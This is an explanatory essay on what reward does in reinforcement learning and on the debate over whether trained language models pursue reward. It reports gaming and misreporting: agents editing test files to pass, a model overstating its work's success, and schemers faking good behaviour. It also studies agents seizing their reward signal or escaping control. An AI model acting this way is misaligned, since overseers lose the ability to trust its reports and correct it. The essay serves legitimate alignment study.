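# Does a trained policy optimise its reward, or keep what the reward reinforced? Two accounts of what reward does in AI training

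## How a reward signal changes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts, the action receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make highly scored behaviour more likely. For years its main uses were games and control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. It is now also a standard stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For language models, the reward comes from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes a test.

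People who study AI safety disagree about what reward does to the system it trains. Some expect training to produce a system that seeks high reward, including reward its designers gave by mistake. Others hold that reward only strengthens whatever was happening inside the system when the reward came, and that the trained system is the sum of what was strengthened, which may have little to do with reward. The two views lead to different predictions about situations that training never covered. Both sides accept the same mathematics, which is short enough to give in full.

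### Policies, episodes and expected reward

A policy is the trained system described as a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over actions. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) uses a thermostat as its simplest case. The input is the room temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings. After many rounds of trial and error, the policy turns the heater on mostly when the room is cold.

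An episode is one run from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. The training distribution is the range of situations in which the policy is scored and updated during training. A heatwave is outside the training distribution of a thermostat trained over one winter.

In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Write θ for the weights and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The expected reward J(θ) is the average return that a policy with weights θ would collect over the training distribution. This average accounts for randomness in both the situations that come up and the policy's own choices. The weights determine J, but the network is not given its value. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following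 Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as "unknown to the learning system". The learner has only samples, each consisting of a situation, an action and a reward.

### The update

Williams's paper introduced a family of learning rules under the name REINFORCE. The simplest member is:

change in θ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

The learning rate α is a small positive number that scales the step, and r is the reward that followed the action. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, has one entry per weight, giving how fast the log-probability of the action just taken would rise if that weight rose a little. A small step along the gradient therefore makes the same action more likely in the same situation. Because the step is multiplied by the reward, a large reward produces a large step, a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged, and a negative reward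 reverses the step and makes the action less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as supervised learning in which the labels are the actions the system itself took, weighted by how well they turned out.

In Williams's set-up, the network receives an input and sends an output to the environment. Only then does the environment return a reward, which the learning rule uses to change the weights. The reward therefore multiplies the weight update and need not be an input to the policy. The thermostat's policy, for example, takes only the temperature as input. It can become very good at collecting reward without containing anything that represents reward.

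A policy with two actions, "left" and "right", and no input illustrates the rule. It has one weight, called a logit, for each action. The probability of "left" is e^(left logit) divided by the sum of e^(left logit) and e^(right logit). Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. The reward is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and the learning rate is 0.1.

Suppose the policy samples "left". For this kind of policy, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.50 = +0.50 for the logit of the sampled action and −0.50 for the other. Multiplying by 0.1 and by the reward of 1 moves the logits to +0.05 and −0.05, which raises the probability of "left" from 0.50 to about 0.525. If the policy samples "left" again, the gradient is a little smaller (1 − 0.525) and the probability rises to about 0.549. If the policy had sampled "right" first, multiplying by the reward of 0 would have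 left it unchanged.

On average, this rule makes the same update as exact gradient ascent on J. Here J is the probability of "left", and at the starting point its slope along the left logit is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, so exact ascent with a learning rate of 0.1 would move the logit by 0.025. The actual rule moves it by 0.05 half the time and by nothing the other half, which also averages 0.025. Williams proved in general that, with a single learning rate for all weights, the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward, provided that the way situations arise and the way rewards follow from actions stay fixed over time.

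### Baselines, PPO and GRPO

Single updates are noisy. The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline b from the reward r and use the difference, called the advantage, in place of r in the update. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action, though it may depend on the situation. With b = 0.5 in the two-action example, sampling "left" gives an advantage of +0.5 and raises the left logit by 0.025. Sampling "right" gives an advantage of −0.5, which lowers the right logit and also raises the left logit by 0.025. The average is the same as before, but the first update no longer depends on which action is sampled.

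A common baseline is the average reward the policy gets in that situation, so the advantage measures how much better or worse than usual the action turned out. For a language model, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) writes the advantage as the reward for a response minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt.

REINFORCE is still widely used to train language models against automatic checks, according to *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026). Two later algorithms that appear often in the literature on reward keep its core method.

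Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Once an action's probability has moved in the favourable direction by more than a set fraction, say 20 per cent, moving it further does not raise the objective, so the algorithm can safely take several steps on the same batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the version with the limit averaged 0.82 and the version without it averaged −0.39. The second average was negative because performance collapsed on one task.

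PPO normally gets its baseline from an extra network, often as large as the policy, that learns to predict the return. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 16 answers out of 64 pass an automatic check and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the method, later used it at larger scale to train its reasoning model R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts.

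In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. If the answer passes, a false start that the model later corrected is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Williams's rule for episodes with a single reward at the end has the same property. Over many samples, the effects on irrelevant parts tend to cancel because those parts also appear in failing answers, but they don't cancel in any single update.

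### One equation, two descriptions

Two descriptions of the REINFORCE update are both correct. On average, the update moves the policy toward higher expected reward, and each individual update makes the actions the policy just took more or less likely.

The literature uses both accounts freely. Williams describes the learning system's objective as finding the weights that maximise expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* also presents GRPO as maximising an objective, but later writes supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), PPO and GRPO as the same gradient with different multipliers. The multiplier is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning but varies with the reward for the reinforcement learning methods, and the paper describes it as the size of the "penalty or reinforcement". On this reading, GRPO trains the policy to imitate its own better answers and move away from its worse ones.

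A small change to the two-action example shows how the descriptions differ. Suppose both actions give a reward of 1 and there is no baseline. Expected reward is then 1 whatever the policy does, so its gradient is zero and so is the average update. Yet each individual update still strengthens whichever action was sampled. A chance run of lefts leaves the policy favouring "left", which makes further lefts more likely, even though both actions give the same reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) studied this effect under the name "committal" behaviour, in a close relative of REINFORCE. With a low baseline, nearly every sampled action is reinforced and the policy settles on what it happened to try, while a high baseline pushes it away from the actions it has just taken.

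That effect is noise, and a sensible baseline removes most of it. With b = 1 in the example above, nothing changes. The dispute over reward is about what the policy does in situations outside the training distribution, which no baseline affects.

Williams gives a formula for a simple unit that outputs 1 or 0 at random, where the probability p of a 1 depends on the unit's weighted inputs. For each connection, the gradient factor in the update is (output − p) × input. The change to a connection is therefore proportional to its input, and if the input was zero, the connection doesn't change, whatever the reward.

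Suppose that such a unit has two inputs, a light and a buzzer, which always come on together in training. Both weights start at 0, the unit outputs 1, and the reward is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.05. The probability that the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are on is now about 0.525, the same as for "left" after one update. The probability with the light alone has also risen, to about 0.512, even though the light never came on alone in training.

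The designer may have meant to reward responding to the light, but J doesn't capture that intention. J averages only over training situations, where a unit that responds to the light alone scores exactly as well as one that responds to the buzzer alone. When one appears without the other, the unit's response depends on which weights grew. Anyone can work out that response from the weights of a unit with two inputs, but nobody can do so for a network with billions of weights, so people use one description or the other to predict what the policy will do.

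### Where a language model starts

Unlike the thermostat and the two-action policy, which start untrained, a language model has already been through a long period of training before reinforcement learning begins. Lambert describes the stages of that training in some detail.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, some news items and a note on the 2009 calendar. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to respond as an assistant, using the same next-token training on a much smaller set of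 worked questions and answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people cannot score every response by hand, so they compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and give any response a score. The policy then trains against that score, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. RLVR works for mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check for success. In both methods the prompt is the situation, the whole response usually counts as a single action, and one prompt with one response makes up an episode.

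Reinforcement learning's share of training has grown quickly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Training DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert expects the share to keep growing. Developers also mix the stages. R1's training began with a small supervised set, moved to large-scale RLVR, returned to supervised training on about 800,000 samples, and ended with a round that combined verifiable rewards with reward models.

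Pretraining matters to this dispute because it gives a language model usable concepts of a reward and of a grader (whatever does the scoring, such as a test suite, a reward model or a person) before reinforcement learning starts. The model learns them from web text, which includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, students' complaints about how examiners mark, and a lot of code published with its tests. It may use these concepts while producing the responses that training scores, and an update could then strengthen that use. A thermostat has no such concepts, so arguments that start from simple agents may not apply to language models, whichever account they support.

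### The two frames

Under the optimisation-target frame, the best way to predict what a trained policy will do is to work out what would score highest under the reward, in both new and familiar situations. If the reward gives high scores to some behaviour its designers do not want (a misspecified reward), the frame predicts that behaviour wherever the policy is capable of finding it.

On the reinforcement account, the best way to predict what a trained policy will do is to ask which computations were active when reward arrived, because those are the ones that grew stronger. On this account, a flaw in the reward shapes the policy only through behaviour that training scored, and the policy pursues reward itself only if training strengthened computations about reward.

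## What it can mean to say that a policy optimises reward

People on both sides of the dispute use the phrase "the policy optimises reward", and they use it for at least three claims:

- Training selects for reward. The learning algorithm favours whatever scored higher.
- The policy performs well. On the training distribution it collects nearly as much reward as any behaviour could.
- The policy pursues reward. It takes an action because it expects reward for it.

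The learning rule alone can be enough to show that training selects for reward, and Williams's proof about the average update shows this for REINFORCE. Finding out whether a policy performs well requires scoring it. It is much harder to find out whether a policy pursues reward, because that depends on what it would have done if it had expected a different action to lead to the reward.

### Selecting, performing, pursuing

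Training can select for reward and still produce a policy that earns little of it. Consider Williams's simple unit again, now with a constant input as well as the light and the buzzer, which come on independently in this example. Light only, buzzer only, both and neither are equally common. The correct output is 1 when exactly one of the two signals is on and 0 otherwise, and a correct output earns a reward of 1.

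With all weights at 0, the unit guesses, and its expected reward is 0.50. The average update is exactly zero, because the push on the light's weight from "light only" cancels the push from "both", and the same happens for the other two weights. Noise in the individual updates will eventually move the weights, but no setting of them takes the expected reward above 0.75, whereas a table with one row for each of the four input combinations would score 1. The unit is limited because it can only add up its inputs, and no weighted sum is high for each input alone but low for both together and for neither.

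Larger systems fail for more complicated reasons. In Schulman and colleagues' robotics experiments, policies trained without a limit on how much the policy could change scored worse on average than random ones.

A policy can also perform well without pursuing reward. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions that legal play can reach, and a table can list a best move for every unfinished one. A player who follows the table never loses, so if a win earns 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, no policy does better against a perfect opponent. If the reward were reversed, so that a loss earned 1, the table would still give the same moves. Expected reward explains the table's entries, because a search program or a long run of REINFORCE used it to produce them, but nothing in the table predicts reward during play.

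A language model that pursues reward may still perform poorly, because it may act on a false belief about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that a model can be wrong about whether a grader is present or about what the grader rewards. The written reasoning of current models suggests that such mistakes happen.

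### Turner's reward optimiser

Much of the present argument goes back to a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. His example is pizza. Suppose that eating pizza normally triggers the reward signal in someone's brain, and offer that person a choice between the signal without the pizza and the pizza without the signal. A reward optimiser takes the signal. (Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure over the pizza unless they were really hungry, though he adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal.)

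This definition concerns choices only. Turner states that a reward optimiser need not represent reward or search for ways to get it. A look-up table could therefore qualify if its rows happened to lead to reward every time reward and task conflicted, while an agent that constantly thought about reward but cared more about the task would not. Turner expects intelligent agents trained by reinforcement learning to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, but he denies that they will mainly value it. A model that sometimes changes its work to please a grader therefore does not refute his claim.

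The test needs a situation where getting the reward and doing the task require different behaviour, and ordinary training may not include one. The thermostat is rewarded when the thermometer reads close to 70°F, which in a normal winter happens only when the room is warm. A thermostat that optimises reward would therefore behave the same all season as one that keeps the room warm. To tell them apart, someone would have to add a third action, such as turning on a small lamp that heats the thermometer but leaves the room cold.

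Turner's essay also argues that designers should stop treating a reward as a statement of how good each outcome is and treat it instead as a schedule for strengthening behaviour. This is advice about choosing rewards, and a designer could accept it and still find that a particular policy pursues reward.

### Definitions that require knowledge of the grader

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a "training-gamer" as a system that understands the process that trains it and optimises for reward on the episode. He uses "reward" loosely, for whatever feedback the training process turns into weight updates, so the term also covers systems that never went through reinforcement learning. An "episode" is roughly the period over which training actively pushes the model to do well, which can differ from a complete run. If training scores each reply in a conversation separately and no later score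 affects the update for an earlier reply, each reply is its own episode, however long the conversation.

Carlsmith then divides training-gamers by motive. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the reward for its own sake. A schemer games training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Both may behave perfectly during training, and Carlsmith compares them on several points, including how they respond to honest tests and how far ahead their aims reach. He also warns that a system with no aim beyond the current episode may fake good behaviour, or even try to escape human control, if that would earn the reward, and that this is more of a worry when the episode is long.

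Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They call a model a reward-seeker only relative to a specified range of inputs, since the same model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in long coding tasks that resemble its training. Their "grader" may be a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation, or a monitor of the deployed model, which makes the term broader than Carlsmith's.

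They also count both of Carlsmith's types. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and a model that seeks approval to avoid modification both do what they believe earns approval, at least while someone is watching. Turner's test might separate the two. The second model, the schemer, seeks reward only while this serves its later aim, so it would not reliably choose reward once training could no longer change it.

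A boat-racing agent in the game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points, and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues exclude it from their definition because nothing suggests that it had any idea of a grader. They also exclude a model that reasons at length about how someone will score it and then does what it would have done anyway. They admit the boundary is blurred, since awareness of a training process comes in degrees and a model's concepts may not match "grader" or "reward" exactly.

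*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay with a mathematical toy model of training, draws a similar distinction between reasoning about reward and behaviour that gets high reward without such reasoning. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that caring about reward in particular is too narrow a category. It uses "fitness-seekers" for a wider family of motivations, and describes some of these as at least as plausible as classic reward-seeking, with different risks.

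The definitions differ on ordinary cases. A table whose entries always lead to the reward is a reward optimiser under Turner's definition but not under the others. A model that looks for the grader's preference in some coding tasks and ignores it elsewhere shows some reward-seeking under Højmark and colleagues' definition, but probably doesn't meet Turner's. A headline saying that "models optimise reward" could describe either case.

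### Foresight, and where the grading happens

Much depends on whether the system has foresight, meaning that it predicts the consequences of its actions before it chooses, and on whether the process that grades it lies inside the environment, where the system's actions can alter it. Combining these two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Grading outside the environment | Grading inside the environment |
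|---|---|---|
| No foresight | A table of good moves at noughts and crosses | A habit of editing the test file, which grew because editing once earned a reward |
| Foresight | A chess program that looks ahead for wins and cannot change how anyone records the result | An agent that predicts that changing its stored score will raise it, and changes it |

The classic fear about reward concerns the bottom right-hand case. Moving the grader out of the system's reach deals with that case, but the system may still find behaviour that the reward scores highly by mistake.

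Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a model used foresight. Højmark and colleagues describe two models that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Either a habit or a prediction about the score would produce this behaviour.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay from 2026, proposes a test to distinguish "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". The test is to change the circumstances so that the behaviour no longer serves its supposed goal, and then see whether it adapts. The essay's example is the tendency of Anthropic's Claude Opus to make work look more successful than it is. According to the essay, when a user explains that he dislikes this and wants it to stop, Opus readily agrees that he feels that way but continues to do it. A model that pursued the user's satisfaction, or even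 the good opinion of a gullible judge, should have stopped, so the essay classes the behaviour as a reflex.

In the discussion below the essay, one of the researchers behind the measurements by Højmark and colleagues objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The reply conceded this and limited the claim about reflexes to part of what people see in everyday use, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The Opus example is also weaker than it looks. If the model's behaviour depends on a belief about an absent grader with fixed tastes, nothing the user says about his own tastes would change that belief, and the behaviour would persist without being a reflex.

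Another commenter argued that when a grader's criteria are long and complicated, a model may be unable to guess them, and the easiest way to score well may be to do what a sensible user would want. A model that pursues reward would then act just like one that pursues the user's goals.

### When the rewards change places

A simple gambling problem shows the difference between several of these cases. If we train the two-action policy until it chooses "left" 99 per cent of the time, then stop training and swap the rewards so that only "right" is rewarded, the policy goes on choosing "left". It performed almost perfectly on its training distribution without ever pursuing reward.

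If training resumes, the policy adapts slowly. Choosing "left" now earns 0, and under Williams's rule without a baseline, a reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. The policy therefore learns only when it chooses "right", which at first happens on average once in a hundred episodes. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 590 episodes on average to return to even odds.

Now suppose the policy is a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Its input includes its past choices and the rewards they earned, and it is trained with the same rule over long episodes in which the rewards occasionally swap. If the weights are then frozen and the rewards swap again, a well-trained network chooses the wrong action a few more times and then changes to the right one, although no learning rule is running. Researchers call this meta-learning, or in-context reinforcement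 learning when the history is in the input of a language model or a similar network.

Bayes' rule can estimate how many "a few more times" should be. Suppose the better action pays out three times in four, the worse one pays out once in four, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that a swap has just happened, so the odds of a swap are 1 to 49. A zero is three times as likely after a swap as without one, so each zero triples the odds. After three zeros in a row they are 27 to 49, and after four they are 81 to 49, which makes a swap more likely than not. Ignoring the chance of another swap, an ideal player therefore changes action after the fourth zero. Training pushes the recurrent network towards that behaviour because that behaviour collects the most reward.

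REINFORCE and PPO are "model-free" methods, meaning that the learning rule has no model of how the environment works and does no planning. Policies trained this way may still be able to plan for reward, since the recurrent network shows that a learning rule without a model can produce a network that tracks where the reward is.

That network's adapting to past rewards is weak evidence that it pursues future ones, because a one-line rule, "change after four zeros in a row", would behave almost identically without expecting any reward. A better test would be to give notice that the rewards have just changed places. A person who believed the notice would change their choice at once. The one-line rule would still wait for four zeros, and so would the recurrent network, because it has no input for the notice. The test would make sense for a language model, which can read the notice. Højmark and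 colleagues based their measurement on the same idea, changing what a model believes about its grader.

During training, the recurrent network's reward is both an input to the network and the number that multiplies the weight update. After training, only the input remains. If someone then changes that input so that it is 1 whenever the network chooses "left", the network will settle on "left", whatever the actual reward for that action. Anyone who says that the network optimises reward therefore needs to specify whether they mean the input or the quantity that was used to update the weights.

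### AIXI, and planners that learn what is good

Nobody disputes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, pursues reward. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that conflict with its history so far. It weights each remaining program by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this weighting, assuming it will choose every later action by the same rule.

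No computer can run AIXI, and no training produced it. It pursues reward because it is defined to. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its own reward if it could, but denies that any real system produced by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI in the limit.

Real planners are harder to classify. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and favours those that lead to good positions. Its search seldom reaches the end of the game, so for most positions it relies on a neural network that has learned to estimate the result. It therefore maximises its own estimate of the reward. If the network puts the chance of winning at 0.9 after one move and 0.7 after another, and the true figures are 0.2 and 0.7, the program will choose the worse move unless the search goes deep enough to correct the error.

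Suppose someone edits AlphaZero so that a loss counts as a win, but leaves its network unchanged. Different parts of the program would respond differently to this reversed reward. In the middle of the game, AlphaZero would still play for what used to be a win, because the network's estimates would be the same. Near the end, the search reaches finished games and scores them by the edited rule, so AlphaZero would start trying to lose.

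Turner expects AIXI to optimise reward, but does not expect this of tree search with a neural network as evaluator. He suggests that the difference probably depends on how much of a system's computation goes into search when it chooses an action. Others argue that more capable planning agents will optimise reward more strictly, because an agent that picks actions by estimated future reward comes closer to maximising actual reward as its estimates improve. This argument is weak because it assumes that the estimates will keep improving. That requires experience of the relevant situations, and an agent in a large world full of irreversible actions cannot try most of them. Its estimates could be excellent for everything it has encountered but wrong about what would happen if it took control of its own reward.

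In some systems, the optimising happens outside the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, say 16, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The system as a whole searches for high reward. Replacing the reward model can change the final answer, even though the language model and its 16 candidates stay the same.

### How far Turner's thesis reaches

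In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, naming PPO and REINFORCE. He still expected to reach similar conclusions about methods that learn a model of the environment, but no longer claimed that the essay covered them.

Critics argue that Turner's note leaves his claim covering little of importance, because people plan important decisions with a model of the world and capable AI systems will too. Reward hacking does not prove that today's language models optimise reward, as some critics say it does, because a habit with no foresight can also exploit a flawed reward. Turner's note doesn't exclude language models either, since PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. The recurrent network is stronger evidence against him, because a policy-gradient method trained it. A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more knowledge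 of the world than that network did, so we can infer even less about whether its policy plans from the fact that its learning rule does not.

This objection does not apply to a narrower version of the thesis, which is only that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximise the reward function. The policy that keeps choosing "left" is enough to prove this.

The response to Turner that proposed this version adds that the researchers themselves pursue reward. They want methods that produce high-scoring systems within limits on computing power, data and model size, and prefer methods that work across many kinds of task. They revise or drop methods that fall short. On this account, selection for reward also happens outside the weight updates. A laboratory selects for reward when it trains twenty policies and keeps the best one, or when it chooses between learning algorithms.

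All this selection makes the surviving policy more likely to perform well. But we can't infer from it whether the policy pursues reward, because even the best-performing of twenty look-up tables doesn't pursue anything. We can't infer this from the narrow thesis either, since it would be true whether nearly every trained language model pursued reward or none did.

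## Why training might produce policies that pursue reward

A policy can collect a great deal of reward without pursuing it, so we need a further argument to expect training to produce policies that pursue reward. Two are common. The selection argument is that a policy aiming at a high score would exploit flaws in the reward, while an honest policy would not. The generality argument is that modern training includes many different tasks, and aiming at a high score works in all of them, while a habit learned in one task may be useless in the next.

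### The selection argument

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a well-known version of the selection argument in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a very wide range of tasks. In outline, she reasons as follows:

1. Alex learns a great deal about the world, including how its own training works and what the people who score it tend to overlook.
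2. Those people make mistakes, so on some tasks the answer they score highest is not the one they would want if they knew what Alex knows.
3. On those tasks, a policy that works out what will score highest earns more than a policy that tries to do what people want.
4. Training moves Alex towards whatever earns more, so Alex ends up working out what will score highest.

Suppose the graders are wrong about 4 tasks in every 100, and each answer they approve of earns a reward of 1. A policy that always does the right thing averages 0.96, and one that predicts the graders correctly averages 1.00. The difference is small, but every mistaken grade pushes the weights in the same direction, toward predicting the graders. Better grading shrinks the difference. Cotra doubts that ordinary corrections would remove it, because penalising a model whenever someone catches it in a deception can teach it either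 to be honest or to avoid getting caught.

Her argument applies whether Alex values reward for its own sake or aims for high scores as a way to get something else it wants.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a stronger conclusion about a narrower class of systems, agents that plan ahead and have to learn from experience what produces their reward. In their main example, a box somehow measures how well the world is going and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. Reward could equal the number on the box, or it could equal the number the camera sees. The agent can easily test this by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera while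 the box shows, say, 0.3. If the reward is 1, the agent learns that it should care about the camera and can ignore the box. Cohen and his colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would then probably try to secure the camera against all interference, with great harm to everyone else.

The paper explicitly assumes, among other things, that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis about the box, and loses little by running the experiment. Critics can dispute any of these, but the underlying assumption that matters most here is that the agent already chooses its actions for the reward it expects. The paper describes what a planner that pursues reward would do, and leaves open whether training a neural network with PPO or GRPO produces such a planner.

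The weak point in Cotra's argument for how such a policy might arise is step 4. Training does move Alex towards whatever gets more reward, but a policy with a separate habit for each of the graders' mistakes would also average 1.00, without having to work out anything about scores. Theorems guaranteeing that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy don't settle which of these policies training would produce, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and they only concern how much reward the final policy collects.

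### Evolution, and everything that goes with reward

Turner's best-known reply is that the same reasoning gives the wrong answer about evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more copies of an organism's genes, but it did not produce animals that aim to spread their genes. People want food, sex, status and the company of their children, and many use contraception. So "we selected for X, therefore we got something that optimises X" is not a valid inference.

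This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the conclusion follows from selection alone, but it is much weaker as a forecast about language models. Our distant ancestors had no concept of gene frequency, so natural selection could not strengthen thoughts about it. A language model has a usable concept of a grader before reinforcement learning starts, and selection can act on that concept as soon as it affects the model's answers.

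Turner's other reply applies directly to AI training. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world. Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. The same is true of anything else that always accompanies reward in training, and there may be many such things. In the earlier example of the unit with the light and the buzzer, the reward likewise didn't favour one signal over the other.

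The reply works as long as the other things always accompany reward. When the reward is flawed, what the designers wanted is usually not one of those things. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Suppose one of the tests is wrong and only incorrect code passes it. An agent that wants to write correct code loses that point every time. The point is earned by an agent that wants every test to pass, an agent that wants reward, or an agent that wants to write correct code but has learned to treat the faulty test as an exception.

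When the reward is flawed, an agent with the intended motive therefore earns less reward than agents with any of several unintended motives, and those agents all earn the same amount. Developers can sometimes remove this disadvantage without fixing the test. If they tell the agent during training that only passing the tests matters, an agent that follows instructions also earns the extra point. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

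### What happens when motives tie

If several motives earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one prevails. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), by the research group Geodesic, shows that the order in which the motives start can determine this. Geodesic studies what models are like just before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

Its simplest model has three actions, two of which are equally good and one worse. Suppose they earn 1, 1 and 0. As in the two-action policy, each action has a logit, which under the average update changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. If the probabilities start at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, the average reward is 0.30, so both good actions have an advantage of 0.70. Their logits rise at rates of 0.14 and 0.07. The more common action pulls further ahead only because the policy samples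 it more often. Geodesic proves that under the exact gradient, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good actions keeps growing in favour of whichever started ahead, as long as there is a worse action left to improve on.

The same equations describe competing motives. In this debate, a motive is a pattern in the policy's behaviour that favours actions the policy expects to bring about some result. The term helps predict behaviour and doesn't imply that the network contains a separate part that is the motive. Geodesic modelled an aligned and a misaligned motive that lead to equal performance on training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere. When it ran training from several starting mixtures of the two, the learning curves on the training task were indistinguishable, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive produced good behaviour outside training.

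Geodesic also tried unequal rewards, where an honest approach that solves 80 per cent of tasks earns 0.8 on average and a hack that always works earns 1. When the hack starts out rare, the policy learns the honest approach first and switches to the hack only if training continues long enough. In a rough calculation, once the policy almost never fails outright, the log-odds of the hack against the honest approach grow at a rate of 0.4 × h × (1 − h), where h is the hack's share of attempts. That rate is about 0.004 at a share of 1 per cent and 0.0004 at a share of 0.1 per cent, so a hack that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common.

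In these models, the higher-scoring behaviour always wins eventually if training follows the exact gradient, but a real training run may stop well before then. Chance also matters with small batches, and some runs that should have stayed honest happened to sample the hack early and kept it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* recommends treating the problem like Bayesian inference, with selection as the update and everything that shaped the model beforehand as the prior. A motive with the largest update can still be unlikely if it began as a very small part of the model's behaviour.

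Reward-seeking probably does begin that way. A pretrained model asked to fix a bug mostly thinks about the bug and only occasionally about the grader. If the two kinds of thought compete task by task, Geodesic's models suggest that thoughts about the grader will lose whenever they earn no more reward, and will take a long time to win even when they earn slightly more.

### The generality argument

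According to the generality argument, a motive that is rare at first could catch up. An update strengthens only what contributed to the scored behaviour, so a trick for one kind of spreadsheet problem is strengthened only when that kind of problem comes up. Every training task has a grader, so reasoning about what the grader will score highly can contribute in all of them. If strengthening that reasoning in one task also makes it more common in the others, it accumulates updates from thousands of tasks, while each local trick is strengthened only by the tasks it applies to.

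*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this with pretraining. Training a model on a page of text makes it a little more likely to reproduce that page and a little better at the grammar and facts that help predict any page. Every page strengthens this general knowledge, so it makes up much of what the model learns. The essay also argues that a policy made up of local habits has no habit ready for a new kind of task. If the model still knows what would score well there, whatever part of it acts on that knowledge will do better than the rest, and training will strengthen that part.

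A policy that seeks reward may also learn faster once a task is under way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) points out that such a policy mainly has to revise its beliefs about what earns reward, and can then reason out how to act. If the developers of a coding environment start penalising slow programs, a reward-seeker that notices can write faster programs in the next episode. If a policy instead has a habit of writing clear but slow code, training has to weaken that habit gradually, over many updates.

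Turner conceded part of this in his 2022 essay. He wrote that when an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, many of the tasks might reinforce reward-focused thinking, while habits specific to one task are reinforced only by that task. He added that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

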